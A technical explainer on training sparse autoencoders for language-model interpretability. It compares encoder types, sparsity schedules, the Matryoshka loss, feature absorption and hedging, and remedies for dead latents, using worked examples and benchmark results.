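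The width of the ramp is a plausible reason DeepMind's recipe starts slowly. Few values fall on a very narrow ramp, so a batch provides little information for adjusting each threshold. Running the recipe with several ramp widths and recording how quickly L0 falls would test this.

A recipe that trains faster does not necessarily produce a better final autoencoder. DeepMind's JumpReLU autoencoders had converged by 8 billion tokens, and they reconstructed at least as well as TopK. Chanin's experience is strong evidence that training affects how JumpReLU compares in short runs, but much weaker evidence about its final quality.

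DeepMind's researchers also ran a more informative test of final quality, in which they kept the JumpReLU encoder but replaced the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty. Reconstruction got worse at a given L0, and one of them later recalled that the result was not significantly better than Gated autoencoders. JumpReLU's advantage over Gated autoencoders therefore required the L0 penalty as well as the threshold in the encoder. This fits the fact that a Gated encoder with shared directions computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder.

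The opposite test would train a plain ReLU encoder with JumpReLU's training method. DeepMind's recipe can't do this because its sparsity penalty works only through the thresholds, so a ReLU encoder, which has no thresholds, would train without a sparsity penalty. Anthropic's tanh penalty can act on the encoder weights directly, so someone could apply it to a ReLU encoder.

P-annealing is the closest existing experiment. It ranks low on reconstruction in SAEBench, which suggests that the threshold itself contributes to the gains, though dead latents or an imperfect schedule could also explain the low ranking.

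### Why schedules go from dense to sparse

Both JumpReLU recipes let many latents fire at first and then increase the pressure to use fewer. Anthropic sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. A schedule could instead start with very few active latents and gradually allow more. *Sparse but Wrong* compares the two kinds of schedule on a toy model.

The toy model has 50 orthogonal features in a space with 100 dimensions. Some features are more common than others, and their presence is correlated. On average, 11 are active at once, so the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders for 30,000 steps. Over the first 25,000 steps, L0 fell steadily from 20 to 11 in one run and rose from 2 to 11 in the other. L0 then stayed at 11 in both runs for the last 5,000 steps.

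The autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, even though it had the right L0 by then.

The reason is that when L0 is too low, blending features in a latent lowers the reconstruction error, just as it did when there were too few latents in the dog and poodle example. This holds even if the features don't often appear together. Suppose feature B accompanies feature A one time in ten, both have a strength of 1, and only one latent can fire. If that latent's encoder and decoder directions both change from A to A + 0.1B, rescaled to length one, the average squared error falls from 0.1 to 0.089.

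*Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version of this for a simplified autoencoder with features at right angles, no biases, and matching encoder and decoder directions. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the autoencoder can activate at once, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from them even if training starts there.

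An autoencoder that has learned these blends can get stuck with them when L0 later rises. Too high an L0 can also produce wrong latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the incentive to learn blends is weaker in that case, so the autoencoder can still recover as L0 falls. Their experimental method for finding the right L0 during training therefore starts with L0 too high and lowers it. The method worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

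The toy experiment shows that going from dense to sparse is safe, but not that it works better than a constant L0. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 11 throughout also learned the features correctly. If the researcher already knows the right L0, a schedule is therefore worthwhile only if it has some other benefit.

He and colleagues found that when they kept k constant in TopK autoencoders, some latents did not activate until about halfway through training. They therefore introduced k-annealing, which lowers k from 4,096, the number of entries in an activation vector, to 50 over the first 10 per cent of training. More latents fire early on and so receive gradients. They liken k-annealing to gradually increasing an L1 penalty, and report that it improved convergence and made latents activate more evenly. They rarely had trouble with dead latents and used no auxiliary loss to revive them.

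Their comparison of TopK with ReLU therefore included a schedule for k as well as a different encoder. They don't report how much of the reduction from 150 active latents to 50 would remain without the schedule. Gao and colleagues' earlier results show that TopK can beat ReLU without k-annealing, so the schedule is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Leaving out a schedule could also put TopK at a disadvantage. In DeepMind's comparison, the penalty rose gradually during training for JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders, but TopK had no equivalent schedule for k. TopK did have an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which may have served a similar purpose. JumpReLU's lead over TopK was slight, so even a small benefit from such a schedule might have removed it.

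Later researchers have used much shorter schedules. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, usually trained on 500 million tokens. The k-annealing ends after 1 per cent of the training steps, or about 5 million tokens, and the warm-up for the sparsity penalty lasts 5,000 steps, or about 10 million tokens. Giving each encoder some version of a dense start makes the comparison fairer, since no encoder gains an advantage just from having a schedule.

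### When the final L0 is wrong

No schedule can fix an L0 that is too low at the end of training. In a smaller toy model from *Sparse but Wrong*, five features are each present 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to appear with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder with the correct weights and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features all picked up some of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of it instead.

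In a language model, this could mean a latent for French poetry also contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", just because the two rarely appear together. Steering the model with this latent would push its activations in a direction that doesn't correspond to any one concept.

A good reconstruction score can hide incorrect latent directions, as the larger toy model shows. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with exactly the right directions, even though every trained latent was incorrect. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

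Changing the encoder doesn't solve the problem, since JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's recipe also had more blended latents when L0 was far from 11. But their L0 tended to stay near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so a somewhat wrong penalty could still give roughly the right L0. With BatchTopK, the researcher sets L0 directly, so a wrong choice stays wrong.

In real language models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring the sign. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In language models, the minimum was sometimes broad, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

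They also tested the autoencoders with sparse probing on over 100 classification tasks. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where decoder directions became much more alike. Most of the publicly available autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. An autoencoder with only 25 latents for the toy model's 50 features had a best L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, because it could represent only the more common features. Even then, its latents picked up some of the features that had no latent of their own.

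The choice between JumpReLU and BatchTopK matters more at high L0, where JumpReLU did much better on sparse probing in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to represent a single feature more cleanly than at 200, while others mixed features more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that BatchTopK's single shared threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others. In the JumpReLU autoencoders, thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose, which fits this explanation. But the two types also had different training losses, so the experiment doesn't show that separate thresholds caused the difference.

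Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250. The SAEBench autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B come from the same layer, and TopK and JumpReLU lead ReLU most clearly there at L0 values below 100. If the estimate is right, blending features improves reconstruction in that range, so part of the lead could come from better blends instead of more accurate latents.

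## Whether changing the loss does more than changing the encoder

Most of the schedules and encoders compared so far are designed to reconstruct activations well with few active latents. An autoencoder can do this with latents that are wrong in predictable ways, so some researchers have changed the training objective, most prominently with the Matryoshka loss.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent from a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But the latent doesn't fire on the word "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

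To find out which latent encoded the spelling information, they asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. This latent's direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When they kept that component and removed only the rest, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the function of the general "starts with S" latent.

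The usual loss favours absorption. Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short", and that they have length one and are at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is s + t, while for other S words it contains s without t. If the autoencoder has one latent for s and one for t, both fire on "short", so L0 is 2 and the L1 norm that the loss penalises is also 2. If the second latent points along s + t instead, it can reconstruct "short" by itself. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but absorption reduces L0 to 1 and the L1 norm to 1.41.

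Even a plain ReLU encoder can produce absorption. If the first latent's encoder row is s − t, the latent outputs 1 on s and 0 on s + t, so it switches off for "short". A better encoder doesn't remove the incentive. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including JumpReLU, TopK and L1 autoencoders, and it was worse in wider and sparser ones.

### Hedging

The blended latent in the dog and poodle example has a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging. It occurs when an autoencoder has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately. In that example, half the dogs were poodles. If only a fifth of them are poodles, the best single direction still contains about 0.24 units of "poodle" for each unit of "dog", and using it instead of the pure "dog" direction lowers the average error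 from 0.2 to 0.15. An autoencoder trained on toy data with the same proportions learned a latent with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because the "poodle" component never makes the latent fire on more inputs. It also doesn't prevent the negative blends that form when two features tend not to occur together. The penalty helped only when the features were weakly and positively correlated and the second feature often appeared alone.

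To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continues training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new ones now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along the new directions. On Gemma 2 2B, this shift was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the level expected from noise in those with 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that shifted most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

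| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Needed for it to occur | one feature implies the other | any correlation, plus too few latents |
| Effect on the general latent | its encoder misses some inputs | its encoder and decoder both contain part of another feature |
| Worst in | wide autoencoders | narrow autoencoders |

Choosing a different width therefore trades one fault for the other.

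### How the Matryoshka loss works

The Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls, targets absorption. The researcher chooses a list of sizes, such as 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 for an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. For each size m, the decoder makes a reconstruction from only the first m latents:

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder column and c is the decoder bias. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

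Loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α × (auxiliary loss against dead latents)

At each training step, the encoder runs once and BatchTopK selects the active latents from all 4,096. The decoder then makes four reconstructions, starting with latents 1 to 128 and adding the next group each time. Latent 40 affects all four reconstruction errors, while latent 3,000 affects only the last. Features that are useful on many inputs therefore tend to end up among the early latents, where they reduce more of the errors.

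Suppose latent 40 represents "starts with S" and latent 3,000 represents "short". On the word "short", the three smaller reconstructions can use only latent 40. If it fires, each of them includes s but misses t, for an error of 1. The full reconstruction is perfect, so the errors add up to 3. If latent 3,000 has absorbed the S direction and latent 40 stays off, each smaller reconstruction misses both directions and has an error of 2. The total is then 6, so absorption now doubles the error on this input.

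The protection against absorption works only between latents in different groups. If both latents were among the first 128, every reconstruction would include both, and absorption would not make any reconstruction worse.

Once trained, a Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoder runs exactly like an ordinary BatchTopK one, with the same encoder and decoder architecture and a single global threshold. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the training method.

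### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues made this comparison with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest of which was 2,048. They matched the data, its order and the training settings to those of the SAEBench autoencoders. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | BatchTopK with Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
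| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The absorption score comes from SAEBench. A linear probe finds the direction for a letter, and the score is the share of that direction in the reconstruction that comes from latents other than the letter's main ones. If the main latents contribute 0.6 units and others contribute 0.2, the score for that word is 0.25. With SAEBench's settings, any other latent with a positive contribution can count, so the score may include some accidental overlap as well as real absorption. Accidental overlap is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

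In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above 200, they were often no longer ahead. With more latents, absorption got worse for every other method but only slightly worse for Matryoshka autoencoders, whose SCR scores generally improved.

Some of these leads are weak evidence. Chanin later advised against using two of the tests, SCR and TPP. SAEBench's sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, so a small lead there could be noise. RAVEL's overall score is more reliable, but the audit didn't cover absorption. Without SCR, the claim that the advantage grows with width depends largely on absorption, a test that uses only the first letters of words.

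Even so, the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is very large, and the encoder was the same in both cases. Changing the encoder reduced absorption much less, and the Gated encoder did worse than annealed ReLU. The encoder matters more for reconstruction at low L0.

### Results on artificial data

*Feature Hedging* argues that the Matryoshka loss reduces absorption but increases hedging. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input alone, so they behave like a very narrow autoencoder, which is where hedging is worst. SAEBench measures absorption but not hedging, so its results could overstate the benefit of the Matryoshka loss.

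SynthSAEBench is more useful here because absorption and hedging should both lower its scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matryoshka autoencoders on it with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. These had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, and the best MCC, despite explaining relatively little variance. On this data, reducing absorption seems to have helped more than any extra hedging hurt.

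They remained ahead on F1 and MCC in most variations of the data, including one with hierarchies up to six levels deep. But about two thirds of the standard benchmark's features belong to hierarchies, and the Matryoshka loss suits hierarchical data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't report a version without hierarchy.

### Balancing the two faults

Absorption and hedging change a general latent's encoder in opposite directions. In the example, absorption changes the row for "starts with S" from s to s − t, while hedging adds some of t. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives each nested reconstruction its own weight:

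Loss = Σₘ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α × (auxiliary loss)

This is the usual Matryoshka loss if every weight is 1, and the ordinary loss if only the full reconstruction has a weight above zero. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, the ordinary loss produced absorption, while training the general latent only on its own reconstruction produced hedging. With a weight of 0.25 on the smaller reconstruction, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the autoencoder learned almost exactly the right features.

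On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768, using ten seeds for each setting. They gave the full reconstruction a weight of 1 and each smaller one a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest reconstruction a weight of 0.32, is a compromise between the ordinary loss and the usual Matryoshka loss. It did better than either on sparse probing and on feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L. It also did better on TPP, but that metric is unreliable.

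Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried giving the smaller reconstructions less weight, but preferred equal weights. The lower weights improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructions but worsened absorption and SCR. If SCR doesn't count, the evidence for equal weights is mainly the absorption result, which would not show any benefit from less hedging.

No single set of weights can suit every pair of features, because some specific features appear with their general feature much more often than others do. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest learning a separate balance for each latent. An automated search in 2026 also modified the Matryoshka loss.

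### Costs and failures

Training with five nested sizes took about 50 per cent longer. SAEBench trained the methods on the same number of tokens rather than with the same amount of computation, but training the other methods for longer is unlikely to close the gap in absorption, because absorption lowers the ordinary loss.

When Bussmann and colleagues used ten groups instead of five, they got slightly less absorption but much worse scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability. Using three groups improved loss recovered but increased absorption. They also tried stopping the larger reconstructions from adjusting the earlier latents. This reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened loss recovered and sparse probing results, so the early latents seem to benefit from training alongside the later ones.

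Dead latents hurt Matryoshka autoencoders at low L0 on SynthSAEBench, and these autoencoders had more of them than ordinary BatchTopK ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the problem to the standard auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reduce the error left by the whole autoencoder. A dead latent among the first 128 should instead help reduce the much larger error left by those 128. Their improved auxiliary loss therefore treats each group separately, though some latents still died.

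The Matryoshka loss also brought no clear benefit on the chess model used to test p-annealing. SAEs trained with it scored about the same as other methods on coverage and board reconstruction at low L0, and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is large in comparison. Another possibility is that facts such as "there is a knight on f3" don't form much of a hierarchy.

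### Training for many sparsity levels

A related loss uses nested sets of active latents instead of nested parts of the whole list. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, start with a TopK encoder and average the errors of several reconstructions:

Loss = average over j of ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

Here x̂ⱼ uses only the j most active latents on that input, and j runs from 1 to a maximum such as 128. An ordinary TopK autoencoder learns to reconstruct well with one value of k. This loss trains the autoencoder to reconstruct well at every value up to the maximum, so the user can choose k after training.

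They trained one such autoencoder with 65,536 latents on 1 billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. It explained at least as much variance as TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas the other two types tended to be less interpretable at 128. When k was lowered after training, it also had fewer latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens.

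Changing the loss adds very little training time. Each step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK with equally optimised code and 10.48 for TopK with OpenAI's original code. Using only every eighth value of j worked just as well. However, the autoencoder didn't keep improving when run with more than 128 active latents, while a BatchTopK autoencoder trained at 128 improved up to about 512.

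Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption, and their loss could make it worse. When only one latent may fire on the word "short", separate latents for s and t leave an error of 1, while a latent that has absorbed both directions leaves no error. The Matryoshka loss penalizes the absorbed solution, but a loss that includes j = 1 rewards it. Losses that use nested reconstructions can therefore favour opposite solutions, depending on what they nest.

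### Better training or a built-in assumption

The Matryoshka results are arguably the strongest evidence that training matters more than architecture. Changing the loss, while keeping the encoder, data and settings the same, nearly eliminated a fault that better encoders had not fixed. Even a plain ReLU encoder was enough in Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment. General latents switched off whenever a more specific latent fired under the ordinary loss, but stayed on under the Matryoshka loss. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such faults are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits of sparse autoencoders.

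But the Matryoshka loss also adds an assumption that some features are more general than others and that a small set of latents should be able to roughly describe any input. On this reading, the gains come from an assumption about how features are organised. Karvonen and colleagues call the Matryoshka autoencoder a hierarchical architecture and think the hierarchy probably explains why it works better at large widths. The assumption is fairly loose, since the researcher sets the group sizes but not which features are general or which specific features belong under them. A specific latent can also have several general ones above it.

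The two readings are compatible, but they have different implications for whether training can replace a better encoder. P-annealing is a better way to achieve the usual goal of few active latents, so it is a direct alternative to the Gated encoder. The Matryoshka loss changes the goal. Its success shows that the choice of loss can affect absorption more than the choice of encoder does, but it doesn't show that a ReLU encoder with this loss would reconstruct Gemma's activations as well as BatchTopK does.

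If the built-in assumption explains the gains, they should shrink when features have no hierarchy. The chess result fits this prediction but has other possible explanations. SynthSAEBench allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove the hierarchy from its data while keeping everything else the same.

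## Whether keeping latents alive accounts for the gains

TopK autoencoders usually have an auxiliary loss that keeps their latents in use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that plain L1 autoencoders usually have none. A new encoder could therefore look better just because more of its latents stay in use. If that explained most of the gains, a ReLU encoder could achieve them too, with training that kept more of its latents in use.

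A formula from Gao and colleagues predicts the reconstruction error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations from their width and k, so it can give a rough idea of how much dead latents increase that error. With k = 32, it predicts about 2 per cent more error for an autoencoder that lost a fifth of its 4,096 latents, and about 19 per cent more for one that lost nine tenths of its 2 million latents, the worst case in their GPT-2 tests. These figures are only a guide, because they treat a dead latent as if it had never existed and the formula describes fully trained autoencoders. They suggest that losing a modest number of latents should not matter much for reconstruction, but losing most of them should.

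### How a latent dies

Write p = w · x + b for a latent's value before the ReLU, z for its activation, d for its decoder column and e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error. On one input, the gradient of the squared error is

−2(e · d)x for the encoder row w, if p is positive, and zero otherwise;

−2ze for the decoder column d.

When p is negative, z is zero, so both gradients are zero. Ordinary training therefore cannot revive a latent that is off on every input. In a TopK encoder, the same happens to a latent whose positive values are never among the k largest.

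Many latents can be in this position before training starts, according to Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. With the biases at zero, they split p into two parts:

p = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector, so the first part is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large entry starts from −10 and never fires, while one with a weight of +0.01 starts from 10 and fires on every input.

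Simon and colleagues summarise this with a ratio γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the encoder rows start in random directions, the share of latents that the ReLU keeps at zero is about

Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ(v) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below v, and 4.26 applies to a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1, 20 per cent at γ = 5 and 42 per cent at γ = 20. It can't exceed half, because half of all random directions point towards μ. A TopK encoder can do much worse. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the limit is 99.2 per cent, because the same 64 latents have the largest values on every input.

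These latents can revive only when other weights change. Some can enter the top k if live latents become less active, which took about 200,000 steps in an experiment on artificial data with γ = 20. Latents whose values are always negative can't revive until the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from its input, has learned the average vector. In the same experiment, some of these were still dead after 2 million steps.

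Keeping latents alive explains the gains better in protein and vision models than in language models. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 per cent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. For every language model they tried, they could train a TopK autoencoder with no dead latents.

Latents can also die during training. Anthropic suggested in February 2024 that the L1 penalty switches some of them off before they learn a useful direction. When such a latent fires, it doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty, so each update makes it fire less. Simon and colleagues add that a high learning rate can kill latents.

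### Resampling, ghost gradients and a slower penalty

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest of these remedies, resampling. Periodically during training, resampling gives dead latents new weights that point towards what the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in each run of their ReLU and Gated baselines on GPT-2, which is why those baselines had so few dead latents. But Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could be dead despite resampling.

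Anthropic's replacement, ghost gradients, adds a term to the loss. Each training step includes a second pass that uses only the dead latents, with the exponential function in place of the ReLU. Since eᵖ is positive and rises with the pre-activation p even when p is negative, a gradient can reach the latent again. The method scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the error vector and measures the distance between the two. It then scales this distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the loss. Because the scaled output is always shorter than the error vector, the gradient tends to raise p.

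Anthropic's autoencoders then had very few dead latents, and often none. They also performed at least as well as resampled autoencoders with the same number of live latents. Comparing autoencoders with equal numbers of live latents is more useful than comparing them at equal width, because it shows whether a remedy does anything beyond adding live latents. The remedy required about twice the computation.

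Anthropic did not use ghost gradients for long. A month later, the team found a bug that had applied the extra loss to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference. In March, Anthropic wrote that bug fixes and other changes had made several of its earlier improvements unnecessary, and it revised its view of ghost gradients.

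The April recipe published on the Transformer Circuits Thread used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training. The L1 penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength over the first 5 per cent of steps, which gives latents some time to learn a direction before the penalty can switch them off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 autoencoders, as long as the penalty rose gradually. Gradually raising the penalty can therefore be enough to keep latents alive in a plain ReLU encoder, at least in some settings.

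### The AuxK loss

TopK has no penalty that could rise gradually, and Gao and colleagues gave it an auxiliary loss called AuxK. On each input, they take the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and use their decoder columns to build an estimate ê of the error that the live latents leave. The total loss is

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖².

AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents miss. Suppose the input is (4, 2) and the live latents reconstruct (4, 0), so e = (0, 2). A dead latent with decoder direction (0, 1) has p = 0.5, which is too low for the top k. Then ê = (0, 0.5) and the auxiliary loss is 1.5² = 2.25, or 0.07 after weighting. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by raising p towards 2. As p rises, the latent may enter the top k and start to work normally.

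AuxK adds only about 10 per cent to the computation, since the main and auxiliary reconstructions can share one pass through the encoder. Gao and colleagues attribute their low share of dead latents mostly to combining AuxK with an encoder initialised to match the decoder.

Later measurements agree. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to text embeddings used for medical search. With 9,216 latents, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. Raising k also reduced the number without AuxK, to 374 at k = 256. Failing to keep latents alive is therefore most likely to distort comparisons at low L0, where encoders also differ most in reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which also weights the AuxK loss by 1/32, at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead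 at any recorded checkpoint.

However, AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so if the latent in the example had p = −0.5, it would contribute nothing to ê and get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly prevents new deaths. As live latents become less active, some drop out of the top k. AuxK keeps these from falling below zero, but it doesn't revive latents that were negative from the start. In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75 per cent to 25 per cent, where it levelled off.

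### Anthropic's pre-activation loss

The JumpReLU recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 includes a simpler remedy, a small penalty on every latent that is below its threshold:

λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − pᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖, with λ_P = 0.000003

Here θᵢ is the threshold of latent i and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its decoder column. Anthropic's formula has the latent's output in place of pᵢ. Taken literally, that formula would give the encoder weights of an inactive latent no gradient, so Anthropic probably uses the pre-activation, as the name "pre-act loss" suggests.

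With a threshold of 0.1, a decoder column of length one and p = −2, the penalty is 2.1 × 0.000003. Its gradient raises p by the same small amount on every input where the latent is inactive. The coefficient, 0.000003, has to be tiny because most latents are inactive on almost every input, and a larger one would make them fire too often.

Unlike AuxK, this loss gives a gradient to latents with negative values, but it ignores the reconstruction error. The gradient for a dead latent's encoder row is proportional to the average input, so the latent moves towards firing on typical inputs, whether or not their reconstructions are missing anything. Once the latent fires, the ordinary loss has to train it to reduce the reconstruction error. Anthropic calls the method "extremely helpful" against dead latents but gives no figures.

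### Starting weights and biases

Gao and colleagues start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so from the first step each latent responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two can then change separately. In their tests on GPT-2, this initialization substantially reduced the squared error. Anthropic also starts the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder. It chooses each starting bias from a sample of data so that every latent fires equally often, and considers this important for avoiding dead latents.

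The decoder bias matters where γ is high. Simon and colleagues start it at the centre of the data, usually the geometric median, so that the constant part of p largely disappears. Before training, this reduced the share of dead latents from 83 per cent to almost none on ESM3, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. This initialisation fails where the activations vary in only a few directions. On the genomic model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99 per cent of the variance, 73 per cent of latents were still dead at the start. Rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions removed the problem.

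The ESM3 results are the best evidence that upkeep alone can greatly improve an autoencoder. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected with an F1 above 0.7:

| Width | Usual start | Bias started at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred autoencoder found more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. The encoder was the same, and apart from width the only difference was the starting value of one bias, which is part of training on any definition. But about three quarters of the latents in this layer die without a remedy. Centring can help much less on a language model where few latents die.

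### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung try to prevent deaths by holding every latent's alignment score, w · d, at 1 throughout training. The rule for the encoder row, given earlier, moves the free vector a along the decoder direction until it meets this constraint:

w = a + αd, with α = (1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²

In two dimensions, the encoder rows that satisfy the constraint form a straight line at right angles to d, and w is the point on that line closest to a. Take d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and a = (1, −0.5). Then a · d = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so α = 0.8 and

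w = (1, −0.5) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 0.14).

As a check, w · d = 0.888 + 0.112 = 1. If the input is 5d = (3, 4), the latent's value before the bias is 4.44 + 0.56 = 5.

Even a free vector that points away from d gives a usable row. With a = (−1, −0.5), a · d is −1, α is 2 and w is (0.2, 1.1), which again satisfies the constraint. Adding any multiple of d to a doesn't change w. One number per latent is therefore redundant, and Brzozowski and Chung remove it by fixing the last entry of a at zero.

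Tied weights are much stricter because they force w to equal d, which is (0.6, 0.8) here. In the earlier example of two overlapping latents, latent A had the direction (1, 0) and needed the encoder row (1, −0.75) to avoid responding to latent E. Aligned training allows that row because its inner product with (1, 0) is 1, but tied weights would force the row to be (1, 0). This probably explains why tied weights reduced dead latents but worsened reconstruction at a width of 16,384, while aligned training improved both.

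Ordinary training can switch a latent off by turning its encoder row away from its decoder column or by lowering its bias. Aligned training prevents only the first. It can still lower the bias, and a bias of −6 would keep the latent in the example off even on an input of (3, 4). A latent that does die also gets no gradient, because the parameter a affects the loss only through the latent's activation. Aligned training therefore makes dead latents less likely but not impossible.

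Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each run used 50 million tokens and took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. At the smallest width, about 20 per cent of the latents in ordinary ReLU autoencoders were dead, compared with almost none under aligned training. Aligned ReLU autoencoders also reconstructed better than ordinary ones on both models, at every width and for all four penalty strengths.

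The ordinary autoencoders that Brzozowski and Chung compared with aligned training may not have been as good as they could be. They had a problem with dead latents that other ReLU autoencoders have avoided. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, for example, left less than 1 per cent of latents dead. Brzozowski and Chung increased the penalty gradually, but they used a learning rate of 0.0003, six times the default in Anthropic's recipe. Gao and colleagues mention that lower learning rates seemed to reduce dead latents. The models and run lengths differ too, so the learning rate may not be the cause.

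For TopK and BatchTopK with 65,000 latents on Gemma, aligned training also left fewer latents dead, and it improved reconstruction over part of the L0 range. Brzozowski and Chung don't say whether these baselines had an AuxK loss. If they had none, aligned training may have only kept latents alive, as an AuxK loss would have.

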